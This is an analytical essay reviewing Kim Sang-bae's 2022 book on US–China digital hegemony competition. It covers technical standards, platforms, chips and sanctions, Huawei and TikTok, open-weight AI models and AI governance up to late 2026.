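# Kim Sang-bae's "US–China Digital Hegemony Competition" (2022)

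## The book, its author and its question

*미중 디지털 패권경쟁: 기술-안보-권력의 복합지정학* (*US–China Digital Hegemony Competition: The Complex Geopolitics of Technology, Security and Power*) is a Korean-language study of the rivalry between the United States and China in digital technology. Kim Sang-bae (김상배), a political scientist at Seoul National University, wrote the book, and Hanul published it in 2022. "Digital hegemony competition" (디지털 패권경쟁) is Kim's name for the contest over who leads digital technology and who sets the rules for its use.

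That contest covers chips, fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks and artificial intelligence, as well as online shops, payment services, social media and video streaming. Much of it is between large companies. In his 2023 essay *플랫폼 국가의 부상* ("The Rise of the Platform State"), which cites the book on this point, Kim contrasts Google, Amazon, Meta, Apple and Microsoft, which have dominated the field so far, with fast-rising Chinese firms such as Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The subtitle's "complex geopolitics" (복합지정학) is his approach to such rivalries, which combines territorial power politics with cross-border flows and the way people describe threats. Throughout his writing on the subject, Kim offers advice to South Korea, an American ally that trades heavily with China.

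### Kim and his earlier books

Kim earned his first two degrees at Seoul National University and a doctorate in political science at Indiana University in 2000. He worked at the Korea Information Society Development Institute, a state research body, and gave it as his affiliation on an early article about the computer industry, written with the American political scientist Jeffrey Hart. He has been a professor at Seoul National University since 2003 and head of its Center for Future Warfare Studies since 2019. In 2022, the year the book came out, he was also president of the Korean Association of International Studies. His profile at The Cipher Brief, an American security news outlet, lists his subjects as cyber security, digital diplomacy, US–China rivalry in information technology and South Korea's diplomacy as a middle power (a state that cannot set the world order alone but can influence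 parts of it).

Kim took most of his analytical tools from four of his earlier books, all published by Hanul. The 2007 book covers standards competition in the computer industry and Japan's defeat in it, and the 2010 book covers how the information revolution affects power. The 2014 book sets out a network theory of world politics, with a title that refers to Arachne, the weaver of Greek myth, and the 2018 book is a study of cyber security and South Korea. Kim also edited *디지털 안보의 세계정치* (2021) ("World Politics of Digital Security"), which he wrote with nine other contributors and which already had US–China competition and South Korea in its subtitle. The 2022 book therefore followed some fifteen years of work on one problem, and parts of its argument are easier to follow in the older cases than in the new one.

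### War, or something else?

Kim put the problem most concisely two years after the book, in a lecture to a software-industry conference, *변화하는 국제정치와 디지털 패권의 미래* (2024) ("Changing International Politics and the Future of Digital Hegemony"). He says that past rivalries for world leadership have led to world wars, and asks whether the US–China rivalry is repeating that pattern or taking a new form that goes beyond military and economic war. He leaves the first possibility open, naming a possible crisis in the Taiwan Strait and raising, with a question mark, a third world war between the two countries.

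The answer depends partly on what "hegemony" (패권) means. In *표준 경쟁으로 보는 세계패권 경쟁* ("World Hegemony Competition Seen as Standards Competition"), Kim (2012) uses the word for a position of world leadership that includes making rules others have to follow, whether or not they had a say in them. The usual view is that a state is hegemonic when it is strong enough to overpower its rivals, and that hegemony passes from one state to another as the balance of strength shifts. Kim found this too narrow because states now compete over knowledge as well as military power and wealth, and companies and other private groups compete over knowledge alongside them.

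Kim borrows an idea from the American scholars Robert Gilpin, George Modelski and William Thompson to connect technology with this kind of leadership. Each era has a *leading sector*, the industry at its technological front, and the state that masters it also tends to lead the world. Kim gave the following sequence in the 2024 lecture.

| Period | Rivals | Leading sectors |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the 20th century | Britain and the United States | Electrical engineering, consumer durables, cars |
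| Second half of the 20th century | The United States and the Soviet Union | Space, aviation, nuclear technology |
| Second half of the 20th century | The United States and Japan | Consumer electronics, semiconductors, computer hardware and software |
| 21st century | The United States and China | Artificial intelligence and related new industries |

Kim's list of leading sectors is loosely defined. The 2012 version left out the Soviet Union and named internet services as the leading sector of the new century. By 2024 artificial intelligence had replaced them, though Kim still put a question mark after it. An era's leading industry is easier to identify once the era is over. The Soviet entry also fits poorly with the others, because the race in rockets and warheads was between governments, while the other contests involved companies selling into markets.

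The sequence is of limited help on the question of war. None of the three earlier pairs fought each other over the sectors in the table. Britain and the United States were allies in both world wars, the Cold War never became open war between the United States and the Soviet Union, and Japan competed with the United States while under American military protection. The century's great wars arose from Germany's challenge to its neighbours and Japan's earlier bid to dominate Asia, neither of which is in the table. The table therefore shows that technological leadership can change hands, or survive a challenge, without a war between the rivals. It cannot show that the American–Chinese case will go the same way, because China, unlike the Japan of the 1980s, is not an ally of the United States.

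### How a standard becomes power

The US–Japan contest matters most for Kim's method. It depended on three things, one of which was the *standard*, a shared technical design that lets separately made products work together. For example, a common plug lets one firm's keyboard work with another firm's computer. Some standards have the force of law, while de facto standards are adopted by the market without anyone decreeing them.

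A *platform* is a digital service or system on which others trade, communicate or build, under rules its owner sets. Android, Google's operating system for phones, is an example. When Google introduced it in 2007, it left the handsets to existing phone makers because it cared more about getting its software onto hundreds of devices than about owning one or two.

The *network effect* means that a platform becomes more valuable as more people use it. For example, a messaging service is useless with only one subscriber, but becomes hard to leave once everybody's friends use it.

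"Wintelism" (윈텔리즘) arose when the three came together in the personal computer. The word combines Windows, Microsoft's operating system, and Intel, which made the processors it ran on. Kim adopted the concept from the American scholars Michael Borrus and John Zysman and developed it in English with Hart, in a chapter of Rosenau and Singh's *Information Technologies and Global Politics* (2002). Narrowly, the term means Microsoft and Intel's joint control over the design of the personal computer. It also refers more broadly to the type of industry that grew up around that control, in which many firms each specialised in one layer of the machine, instead of a few giants making everything themselves.

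The control began in 1981, when IBM chose Microsoft to supply the operating system for its first personal computer, which used an Intel processor. Other manufacturers copied the IBM machine. Every copy needed the same two components, so competition among these manufacturers lowered prices and enlarged the market for Microsoft and Intel. More users attracted more software developers, whose programs attracted more users. The two suppliers also increased demand for each other's products, since a faster chip needed a new operating system to make use of it, and a new operating system sold more readily when people were replacing their old machines. By the 1990s Microsoft's systems ran on about nine in ten of the world's personal computers. In 1992 Intel had 73 percent of the market for the most advanced processors, against 8.5 percent for Motorola, the next largest. Quality alone does not explain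 this success. Kim and Hart point out that Apple's Macintosh lost even though some experts thought it was the better design.

Microsoft managed the standard through a policy that Borrus and Zysman called "open but owned". It opened the interfaces through which programs interact with Windows, so that anyone could write software for the system, but kept most of the source code, the human-readable text of Windows, private. Outside developers could therefore build on Windows but not alter it, and what they built would run on nothing else. Whenever a new version appeared, they had to adapt their products and users had to learn the system again. Kim compares this to a game whose rules keep changing, so that all the players must stop and wait until the new rules are fixed. A firm has to protect its property enough to keep imitators from profiting from research it paid for, but not so much that it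 slows the spread of its own standard.

Economists explain this by network effects and by customers who cannot afford to switch. Kim and Hart accept that explanation but hold that it leaves out power between states. They turn to Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, who wrote that structural power "confers the power to decide how things shall be done". Strange did not write about technical standards, but Kim and Hart argue that control of them is a clear case of structural power, because every firm that entered the computer business had to accept Microsoft and Intel's terms before it could compete.

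One can object that this was the power of two companies, and that Microsoft's interests were not Washington's. The chapter partly answers this objection. Microsoft and Intel lobbied the American government for stronger protection of intellectual property, and the government pressed other countries for it through the World Trade Organization (WTO) and bilateral deals. It went further with China, making stricter enforcement a condition of normal trade status and of American support for China's WTO membership. This shows a state working for its leading firms. It is weaker evidence that the state could use the firms' position for its own ends, and Kim did not treat state and firms as a single actor until his later work on the "platform state".

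### Japan's defeat and China's first attempt

Japan in the early 1980s looked well placed to overtake the United States in personal computers. It was strong in memory chips and displays, and its factories seemed suited to making a standardised, mass-produced machine. It also had its own standard, the PC-98 series from the electronics company NEC, which was the only home-grown rival to Wintel anywhere apart from Apple. NEC was protected largely by the Japanese language, which foreign machines handled poorly. That protection ended in the early 1990s, when IBM's Japanese subsidiary developed DOS/V, an operating system that let ordinary IBM-compatible computers process Japanese without trouble. The American manufacturer Compaq arrived in late 1992 with prices so low that the Japanese spoke of a return of the "black ships", the American squadron that had forced their ports open in the 1850s. NEC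 gave up its standard in September 1997.

Kim attributes Japan's failure to its institutions and strategy, not to bad engineering. Tight corporate groups and a ministry that steered research had worked well for mainframes and for hardware generally, but software and the personal computer called for a more decentralised approach. Japanese firms and officials had also spent decades trying to beat IBM at mainframes, and they kept trying after the industry had moved to small, networked computers. Drawing on his 2007 book, Kim lists three abilities that a challenger needs: keeping up as the manner of competing changes, having institutions that suit the technology, and forming a vision of the technology's future that others adopt. He judges that Japan fell short in all three.

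China's first attempt at a standard of its own also failed, though less visibly. From the late 1990s the government put large sums into Linux, an operating system whose source code is open to everyone, partly because officials disliked depending on Microsoft. The best-known result was Red Flag Linux, a company founded in 1999 with backing from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Microsoft seemed to give way. In 2003 it opened the Windows source code to some sixty countries, including China. It also tolerated piracy and cut the price of Windows and Office, which cost hundreds of dollars elsewhere, to between seven and ten dollars, so that a pirated disc could cost more than the real thing. By 2007 Windows had about 90 percent of the Chinese market, and Beijing was requiring computer makers to install legal software. Microsoft earned only about 700 million dollars a year there, roughly 1.5 percent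 of its worldwide revenue, but China had dropped its own standard and adopted Microsoft's.

Cases like this are the best support for the view that digital rivalry differs from the older kind, because nobody conquered anything and the side that appeared to yield got what it wanted. But the stakes in these cases were small. Microsoft thought an operating system for office computers was worth a price war, but no government in the early 2000s thought its survival depended on one. These cases therefore don't show how states behave when they believe their survival is at stake.

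In the 2012 article Kim turned from Microsoft to Google, whose dominance he calls "Googlearchy". Google illustrates *network power*, which comes from a position in a web of connections rather than from the resources a state or a company owns. Google ranked websites it did not own by counting the links to each, and it became the gate through which people reached them. By the end of 2009 it handled two-thirds of the world's searches. Advertisers had to come to the same gate, so each casual search added to Google's income.

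States can hold such positions too. In his 2024 lecture, Kim said the United States leads China both in quality and in its position at the centre of the network. Until recently, he said, Chinese firms had learned their trade inside an ecosystem that Americans ran.

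## Technology, standards and attraction: the three levels of competition

In his 2024 lecture, Kim divided the digital rivalry into three levels, which he also described as a three-step threshold. *Technology competition* is over who makes the better chip, phone or program. *Standards competition* is over whose technical design others must adopt to connect or sell. *Attraction competition* (매력 경쟁) is over whose services, content and model users and countries choose willingly. Policy and politics are a further variable, since a government can alter the result at any level.

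Kim's 2012 article also set out three dimensions, but these were technical standards, institutions and ideas, and he treated all of them as kinds of standard. The newer scheme gives technology its own level and puts more weight on what users want.

A lead on one level does not carry over to the next, because people choose for different reasons on each. On the level of technology, engineers can compare two chips by testing them. On the level of standards, a computer buyer also considers which programs the machine runs and what everybody else uses, which is why the Macintosh and NEC's PC-98 lost to Wintelism. On the level of attraction, people may need a company's standard to connect with each other, but that does not make them like whatever else the company offers.

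Kim rated Google's search technology the most advanced of any company's, and Google led the search market worldwide. It entered China in 2006, accepted the government's censorship rules and developed services for local users. Yet in the third quarter of 2008 it had 27.8 percent of the Chinese search market, against 63.3 percent for the local firm Baidu. Google also had frequent friction with the authorities, so it is hard to say how much of the gap came from users' preferences and how much from official pressure. The same difficulty affects most of the Chinese cases.

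### Android, iOS and HarmonyOS

Phone operating systems compete at all three levels. In an essay from about 2021 on platform competition, Kim reported that Google's Android had 72.5 percent of the world market at the end of 2020 and Apple's iOS had 26.9 percent. In China, Android had more than 80 percent and iOS 19 percent. Chinese phone makers gave their systems their own names, but Xiaomi's, for example, was Android with some Chinese features added.

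At the level of technology, Huawei showed that a Chinese firm could produce a substitute for Android. It had expected American sanctions and had worked for years on HarmonyOS, which it unveiled in August 2019, three months after the US government ordered American companies to stop dealing with the company. The core of Android was already free for anyone to use through the Android Open Source Project, so writing the code was probably never the main obstacle.

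The obstacle was Android's position as the standard, since developers write for the system that most people have. Huawei made HarmonyOS compatible with Android apps so that its phones would have apps from the start, but this also let developers keep writing for Android. Kim therefore saw the task as building a whole mobile ecosystem, not only an operating system.

App stores are the other part of that ecosystem. Apple lets iPhone users install apps only from its own store and takes 30 percent of sales. Google charges the same rate in its Play store but allows other stores. China had no Play store after Google's quarrel with Beijing in 2010, so each phone maker ran its own store and developers had to prepare their apps for several. In early 2020 Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo began building a shared system, the Global Developer Service Alliance. Only Huawei was under American sanctions at the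 time, but Kim reports that many believed the others could be next.

On attraction, Kim expected users in China and abroad to have little interest in a Huawei phone without Gmail, YouTube and the Play store. The prediction makes sense for Europe or Latin America, but it is less convincing for China, where by his own account YouTube was blocked and the Play store had been unavailable for ten years.

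Most phones in China ran on Google's Android, which made it the standard there, but Google could not sell apps through them. Apple had less than a fifth of the Chinese phone market, yet by Kim's figures about half of its App Store sales came from China.

### China's quantity and America's quality

Kim's view of who is ahead rests on four premises. China leads in quantity and the United States in quality. The American lead comes from a central place in open networks as well as from better technology. Sanctions slow China but also push it to build its own ecosystem. China can also draw on its size and on political means, so its technology alone does not decide the outcome.

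To compare quantity and quality, Kim uses two measures of research input (spending on research and development, and the number of researchers) and two of output (papers in indexed scientific journals, and patent applications). He concludes that China has caught up in applied technology but is still weak in the original inventions that applications depend on. He leaves open whether China can turn its quantity into quality.

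In *인공지능 기술특성에서 바라본 미·중 기술경쟁의 전개과정* ("The Course of US–China Technology Competition Seen from the Characteristics of AI Technology"), Kim Jun-yeon (2023), a researcher at South Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute, gathers figures that show the same split. Several come from Stanford University's *AI Index*.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 2013–2017 | 49,096 | 30,966 |
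| Deep-learning patent applications in Europe, 2017 | 652 | 101 |
| Machines among the 500 fastest supercomputers, 2022 | 162 | 127 |
| Share of those 500 machines' computing power, 2022 | 10.6% | 43.6% |
| Share of citations to AI conference papers, 2021 | 15.3% | 29.5% |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2021 | 5.9% | 39.6% |
| Private investment in AI, 2021 | $17.2 billion | $52.9 billion |

China is ahead in the first three rows, which are counts, and well behind in the rest. The supercomputer figures show this most clearly because they cover the same list of machines. China had more of them, but the American ones did about four times as much work.

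By Kim's own theory, though, the four indicators are imperfect measures of power, because they count what a country has, whereas network power comes from a position that others cannot avoid. A patent application, for example, does not show whether anybody needs the invention. The figures on quality have faults too, because private investment reflects the depth of American capital markets as much as the merit of the technology. Citations are better evidence because they record use by others.

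The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that, as Kim Jun-yeon notes, are needed to manufacture chips at the 5-nanometre scale or below. Some of these machines contain more than 300,000 parts from over 700 suppliers. Much of the world's advanced chip production depends on this one firm, although the Netherlands would rank far below the United States and China on total research spending. Counting Dutch patents would not reveal this dependence either.

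### Openness, containment and chips

Kim uses "the effect of openness" to mean the advantage a leader gains by letting others use its technology. Kim Jun-yeon explains this effect using the example of TensorFlow, Google's free software for building AI systems. TensorFlow comes in ready-made modules, so a company can use deep learning without understanding it thoroughly. This saves the company time and gives it less reason to develop a rival, while more people get used to Google's tools. On this account, American firms keep their lead in the basic design of AI, where experience accumulates and latecomers struggle, and give away the later stages, where a newcomer could otherwise enter.

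Kim uses "the effect of containment" for what sanctions achieve by cutting a rival off, and also describes a reverse effect, in which the rival builds for itself what it can no longer get. Openness and sanctions work against each other. Openness keeps the follower dependent because the leader's technology is cheap and always available, and sanctions remove that assurance.

Semiconductors are the main test. In the essay of about 2021, Kim wrote that nearly all the world's chips used original American technology, while China accounted for about 45 percent of demand and spent more on importing chips than on crude oil. Beijing's industrial plan aimed for 70 percent self-sufficiency. Washington pressed the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to stop supplying Huawei and sanctioned SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. In October 2022 it went much further and in effect barred the sale to China of advanced chips,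 chipmaking equipment and software containing American technology.

Events since then mostly support the second half of Kim's claim, that sanctions push China to build its own ecosystem. The publisher's text for a later volume to which he contributed, sold by Librairie Coréenne as *Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of International Politics*, notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek produced its startling model of early 2025 despite the controls. It adds that restrictions on the H20, an Nvidia chip, led ByteDance and Tencent to use Huawei's AI chips instead. Huawei thus gained large customers that it might not have won on the quality of its chips.

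In a more ambitious example, the Chinese developer Z.AI had reportedly completed a one-gigawatt data centre by July 2026 using only Chinese chips. A centre of that size draws about as much power as 750,000 households. In *미중 AI패권 경쟁...누가 무엇을 잠그나* ("The US–China AI Hegemony Contest: Who Is Locking Up What?"), Ahn Kwang-seop (2026), a columnist and adjunct professor at Sejong University, takes this as a reason to think China can now keep going if cut off. He also warns that the report relied on anonymous sources and that the centre was only partly in operation. China remained furthest behind in high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need and which comes almost entirely from South Korean firms.

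It is harder to show that sanctions also slow China, because nobody can observe what its firms would have built without them. The clearest sign is in chipmaking equipment. Washington had asked the Netherlands and Japan to join its chip sanctions, and in 2023 Kim Jun-yeon reported a prevailing view that China could not soon make its own version of ASML's machines and catch up in the most advanced manufacturing.

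Kim's premise that sanctions slow China's technological progress but also push it to build its own chip industry broadly holds, though the evidence for the first effect is weaker. A ban stops deliveries at once, while a domestic industry takes years to fill the gap, so people who judge the policy after one year could reach the opposite conclusion from those who judge it after ten.

### Scale, politics and online shopping

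Consumer platforms best support Kim's premise about scale and politics. In his essay from about 2021, he observed that most Chinese platform companies began by copying an American business. Alibaba followed Amazon, Baidu followed Google, and the video site Youku followed YouTube. China's home market was so large that a copied idea was enough to earn enormous sums, even when the technology lagged. Amazon left China after fifteen years, and Alibaba held about 62 percent of Chinese online retail.

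American and Chinese firms later imitated each other. Kim reports that Facebook considered moving from an open social network towards a messaging service like Tencent's. Chinese firms also expanded abroad. Alibaba bought Lazada, a leading online marketplace in Southeast Asia, in 2016, and its payment affiliate bought stakes in local payment services across the region.

In a brief for Seoul National University's Asia Center in June 2024, Kim discussed a newer group made up of AliExpress, Temu and the clothing seller Shein. Temu collects data on what shoppers want and gives it free to manufacturers, who use it to test the market. Some of the goods it lists do not exist yet and are shown in AI-generated pictures. When orders arrive, the factory makes the product and sends it straight to the buyer by air, which avoids the cost of a large warehouse and a chain of middlemen. The companies also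 accept losses at first, relying on investors' money while they flood a new market with very cheap goods and drive out competitors, until they have enough loyal customers to benefit from the network effect.

Whether this counts as attraction is debatable. Temu's customers choose it freely, but mainly for its low prices, which may not last because they depend on investors' patience. Kim's definition does not distinguish between liking a service and liking a discount. A theory of hegemony needs that distinction because people who only want the discount will leave when a competitor offers a better one.

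Scale also has different political effects at home and abroad. In China, the government kept American competitors out or made them accept its rules. Abroad, the Chinese sellers' success prompted foreign governments to act against them. By mid-2024, the US government was preparing to tighten a rule that since 2016 had let in parcels worth up to 800 dollars duty-free. Germany was investigating pollutants in goods bought on Temu, and the lower house of the French parliament had voted to impose a levy on very cheap clothing and ban advertising for it. The premise is sound for the home market. In foreign markets, size can win customers quickly, but it also gives other states a reason to intervene.

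### Closed and open AI models

The 2022 book covers chips, AI and platforms. In the December 2024 lecture, Kim added two points that have since become more important. He asked whether Nvidia's graphics processors, which run most advanced AI, were taking over the position Intel once held. He also divided AI developers into a closed camp, with OpenAI and Google, and an open camp, with Meta and Alibaba. These camps don't divide by country, since the open one included both an American and a Chinese company.

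The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and adapt it. With a closed model, customers can only send requests to the developer's computers.

By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and trailed the strongest American models by some months. Jang Yu-mi (2026), in *딥시크·키미 뜨자 美·中 동시에 빗장* ("As DeepSeek and Kimi Rise, the US and China Bolt Their Doors at Once"), reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had scored competitively with leading American models on many tests. American start-ups that could not build their own models had been adapting Chinese ones to save money.

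Two of Kim's premises need changing in light of this. "Quantity in China, quality in America" still describes advanced chips, but it no longer describes AI models well, because the gap in quality has shrunk to months. Openness, which Kim treats as an American advantage, benefits whoever gives away the most useful technology, and in AI models that is now largely Chinese companies.

American officials and companies dispute how China got so close, pointing to *distillation*, the practice of training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese competitors of copying their models' abilities this way. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in July 2026 that proof of theft could justify sanctions. If the accusation is right, part of China's progress depends on continued access to American models, and the American lead in original work is larger than test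 scores suggest.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended Chinese open models in the same week and said that free AI was good for chips and data centres. Ahn reads this as business sense, because most computers that run Chinese models outside China contain Nvidia chips, so each new user of a Chinese model adds to Nvidia's sales. The chip and software that set the standard for personal computers were both American, whereas open AI still uses American chips but its software is increasingly made elsewhere.

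Both governments have considered closing this channel. Jang describes American proposals to deny government contracts to companies that use Chinese models, or to make such companies apply for permission. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that two laboratories with closed models wanted the state to remove their open competitors. China's commerce ministry discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to stop foreigners from downloading model weights while still letting them pay to use the models over the internet. The ministry also sought views on limiting the overseas manufacture of advanced chips designed by Chinese firms.

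These were still proposals in July 2026, and Chinese companies warned officials that they would lose developers and customers overseas under the restrictions. In Kim's terms, Beijing would protect its technology but weaken its standards and its attraction. Foreign developers could keep the weights they already had, but for newer models they would depend on a service that the Chinese government could switch off, the kind of dependence that led Huawei to write HarmonyOS.

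## How a technology becomes a security problem: complex geopolitics

A government can treat its dependence on a foreign company's chips or network equipment as a business risk or as a threat to the nation. Kim uses complex geopolitics to explain how a government moves from the first view to the second. He gave a short definition of the concept in December 2022 in *디지털 지정학 시대의 경제안보와 기술동맹* ("Economic Security and Technology Alliances in the Age of Digital Geopolitics"), an essay for *Trade & Security*, the journal of South Korea's export-control agency (전략물자관리원).

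### What the approach combines

Kim starts from classical geopolitics, which Park (2023), in *Rethinking Geopolitics*, describes as an attempt to guide grand strategy by using geography to explain events. It explains alliances and why Taiwan's position matters to both Washington and Beijing. In the December 2022 essay, Kim says that returning to classical geopolitics would not be enough, and adds three things.

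Complex geopolitics includes cyberspace, where a hacker on another continent can reach a power station as easily as one next door. An analyst who looked only at maps would miss this. Complex geopolitics also includes the flow of capital across borders in a global market, which is needed to explain why Huawei relied on chips made with American technology and why American allies had Huawei equipment in their networks to begin with.

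The last addition is the way people describe threats, which Kim considers about as important as the threats themselves. He draws on the Copenhagen School, a group of European security scholars who use the term *securitisation* for turning an issue into a security matter by speaking of it as one. In a survey of Korean geopolitical research, Lee Seung-wook (2024) describes a related tradition in geography, critical geopolitics, which studies speeches, policy papers and even films and games for the interests behind them. Chi and Flint (2009), in an earlier Korean review of the field, report critics' complaints that this work neglects economics. Kim's approach is less open to that complaint because it includes companies and markets.

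Complex geopolitics is more open to an objection from Park, who blames the confusion over the word "geopolitics" on too broad an understanding of geography and wants to put geography back at the centre. By that standard, a dispute over software hardly counts as geopolitics. This disagreement is partly about a label, but combining so many elements also has a real drawback, because an analyst can nearly always find one that fits the outcome.

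Complex geopolitics also differs from the view that the United States and China are in a new Cold War. Kim accepts that the phrase has some basis, given American appeals to democracy and human rights against China. But his 2023 platform essay compares the rivalry to competition between platforms. Members of each camp draw closer together, and the hard question is how open and compatible they remain with outsiders. On this view, how much business the two camps still do with each other has to be established case by case, whereas the phrase "Cold War" implies that they do little.

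### From small incidents to a dispute between states

In Kim's theory, emerging security (신흥안보) deals with the order of events. "Emergence" is a term from complexity science for many small interactions producing a pattern nobody planned, as when ants build a mound. In an April 2023 keynote to a Korean–Japanese forum, Kim applied the idea to dangers that begin in everyday life.

Kim uses influenza to explain how a technology becomes a security problem. When one family or one village falls ill, nobody talks about national security. Once enough cases accumulate, the problem changes in kind and becomes an epidemic. The epidemic then becomes linked to other issues, such as the economy and the environment, until existing systems cannot cope. Finally, it crosses what Kim calls the geopolitical threshold, when governments close borders and large powers quarrel, as they did over COVID-19.

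The process can also run in the opposite direction, which Kim calls feedback. A war or a rivalry between great powers can bring out weaknesses that had been harmless, as when a government exploits another country's reliance on a single supplier. Kim said in the keynote that this feedback is much stronger in Northeast Asia than elsewhere. He also said that the thresholds fall as issues become more closely connected, so smaller disturbances can set off a crisis.

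### Huawei's 5G equipment

In the Huawei case, the accumulation consists of cyber attacks. Kim (2023), in *The Evolution of Cyber Security*, describes how hacking by individuals and groups became more frequent and varied until people began to discuss it as a form of war between countries. States that had once directed hackers secretly also began to attack more openly. Defence is difficult because the internet is full of gaps, and Kim compares it to stopping invisible spears with a shield of netting.

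Huawei was ahead in 5G equipment when American officials argued that its products contained *back doors*, hidden ways into a system, through which data important to national security could leak. Competition over network equipment thus became an issue of cyber security and then of data security. The US government restricted imports of Huawei's products and later cut off much of its chip supply. In the December 2022 essay, Kim notes that similar disputes followed over surveillance cameras, drones and social media.

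Washington then pressed its allies in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group (Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Britain) to ban Huawei. In late 2018 Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, said the decision on Huawei should not be political, as Doshi and McGuinness (2021) recount in *화웨이와 역사의 만남* ("Huawei Meets History"). Kim reports that the allies joined the American campaign, split and then regrouped. China responded by selling 5G equipment to countries in its Belt and Road infrastructure programme.

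In August 2020 the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, announced the Clean Network, a plan to keep Chinese products out of mobile networks, app stores, cloud services and undersea cables. In September China proposed its own programme, the Global Data Security Initiative, which called for worldwide rules that all countries would help write and that would respect their interests.

The later steps of Kim's sequence fit this history well, but the first does not. The attacks he describes did not come through Huawei's equipment. Two of his main examples, the breach of the American software company SolarWinds and the ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline, happened in 2020 and 2021, after the dispute had begun, and he connects them with Russia. Kim also writes that the United States used national security as a pretext (빌미) for import restrictions meant to hold back Huawei's technical advance.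 If so, the rivalry came first and drew attention to the weakness, which makes Huawei a better example of feedback than of emergence.

The danger may still be real. Doshi, de La Bruyère and colleagues (2021), in *"사이버 강대국"으로서의 중국* ("China as a 'Cyber Great Power'"), compared what Chinese officials and companies said abroad with what they said at home. Abroad they spoke of free markets and cooperation, while at home government, industry and academic writers discussed the risks of depending on foreign technology and suggested that a state could use commercial networks aggressively to gain power and influence. Doshi and McGuinness add that great powers have fought over telecommunications since the 1840s, and that states careless about their networks have sometimes suffered serious harm. This is evidence of a motive and a known method, but it doesn't show that Huawei installed a back door.

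### The earlier dispute with Japan

In the 2024 lecture, Kim compared the Huawei case with America's dispute with Japan over *dual-use technology*, which has both civilian and military uses. His two examples were Japanese semiconductors in relation to American missiles, and Japanese technology for silencing submarines in relation to American nuclear submarines. The submarine example probably refers to the Toshiba affair of 1987, when it came out that a Toshiba subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter propellers.

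American unease went beyond particular products. *Clashes of Techno Statecraft*, a study of US–China technology rivalry and South Korea's strategy, mentions that Fujitsu, Japan's leading computer maker, tried to acquire the American chipmaker Fairchild in 1987. The American defence industry had relied on military research "spinning off" into civilian products, which was proving less efficient than Japan's commercially based system.

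A rival's commercial success could alarm Washington even when the rival was an ally, as Japan was. Kim argues that Huawei raised a further problem because its products form a network. A buyer can test a memory chip and stockpile it, but network equipment receives software from its maker for years after the sale, so inspecting it at purchase cannot establish what it will do later. American fears about Huawei were therefore harder to confirm or rule out than those about Japan.

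### TikTok and the splinternet

TikTok fits the idea of accumulation better than Huawei does. One person's viewing history is of little use to a foreign government, but records on a large part of a population might be useful. TikTok also raised fears of influence, because its recommendation algorithm chooses what each user sees next. Kim had described a kind of information warfare that aims to disrupt how people think, and not only to give them a false message. In the 2024 lecture, he listed that year's American law against TikTok among measures that regulate AI products on economic security grounds.

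The law required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, and President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement. In January 2026 a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners became responsible for American users' data and the algorithm's security. ByteDance kept just under 20 percent of the venture and continues to supply the recommendation technology under licence. The settlement addresses data storage more fully than it addresses fears about influence on users.

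Data sovereignty is the claim that a state should control data about its own people and territory. *Diverging Data Strategies of the United States, China, and the EU* describes the American policy towards data as "data liberalism", the Chinese policy as "digital protectionism" and the European Union's as "data mutualism". Although the United States promotes the free flow of data, it made an exception for TikTok because the data might flow to China.

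Kim connects such disputes with the *splinternet*, an internet divided into separate blocs. In the December 2022 essay, he cites a 2018 forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chairman, that the internet would split into one led by the United States and another led by China. Kim sees signs of this in divided chip supply chains, rules that keep data inside a country, separate shopping and payment systems, and differences in censorship. A country with close ties to both powers, such as South Korea, might then have to choose between them.

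Kim treats this division into two halves as a possibility, and the evidence supports that caution. In the 2024 lecture he mentioned that 10 percent of users on GitHub, an American site where programmers share code, were Chinese in 2021. The European approach to data also doesn't fit neatly into either half. TikTok suggests a messier outcome, in which the same service continues in many countries but has different owners and data rules in one of them. ByteDance already ran a separate app, Douyin, for users in China.

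### AI as a security issue

In the 2024 lecture, Kim applied the same sequence to AI and said the AI contest was still "emerging". He divided it into competition over technology, norms and arms.

The competition over norms begins with different ideas of what needs protecting. Kim names social safety, economic security, the stability of the political system, military security and human security, and says the United States, China and the European Union compete by appealing to such ideas. He doesn't say which power appeals to which idea, but his examples suggest some matches. The American measures he lists, against Chinese facial-recognition companies, Chinese language models and Chinese firms' use of American cloud services, are about economic security. China's restrictions on ChatGPT are easier to connect with political stability. The EU's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by their risk to people's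 safety and rights, comes closest to social safety and human security.

The United States and China also prefer different forums. According to Kim, the United States came late to the Global Partnership on AI, founded in June 2020, and joined to counter China. It has since worked through small groups of allies, including the G7, whose Hiroshima Process deals with AI. China favours rules made through the United Nations and also uses Belt and Road and the BRICS group of emerging economies. It put forward a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and the Shanghai Declaration in July 2024. Each side's choice suits its interests as well as its principles, since a forum with many developing countries gives China more potential supporters than the G7 does.

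Separate talks, known as REAIM, cover the responsible use of AI by armed forces. Kim discusses them in the context of drones, AI-supported command systems and deepfakes, and asks whether AI could reshape an international order built around nuclear weapons. In the Korean text of his 2023 cyber essay, he had raised the more practical worry that an attacker might hack an autonomous weapon and turn it on its own side. Such a weapon might also malfunction without any attacker as software becomes larger and more complex.

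By autumn 2026, the US and Chinese presidents were discussing the control of AI. Jeong Hyeon-jeong (2026), in *美·中 AI 규제 온도차* ("US and China Differ on AI Regulation"), reported on Xi Jinping's visit to the White House on 24 September. Both presidents spoke of the need to communicate about AI. Trump, who calls advanced AI "superintelligence", wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave the matter as it was and that China felt the same. He called the Justice Department America's safeguard. Xi stressed that AI must remain under human control.

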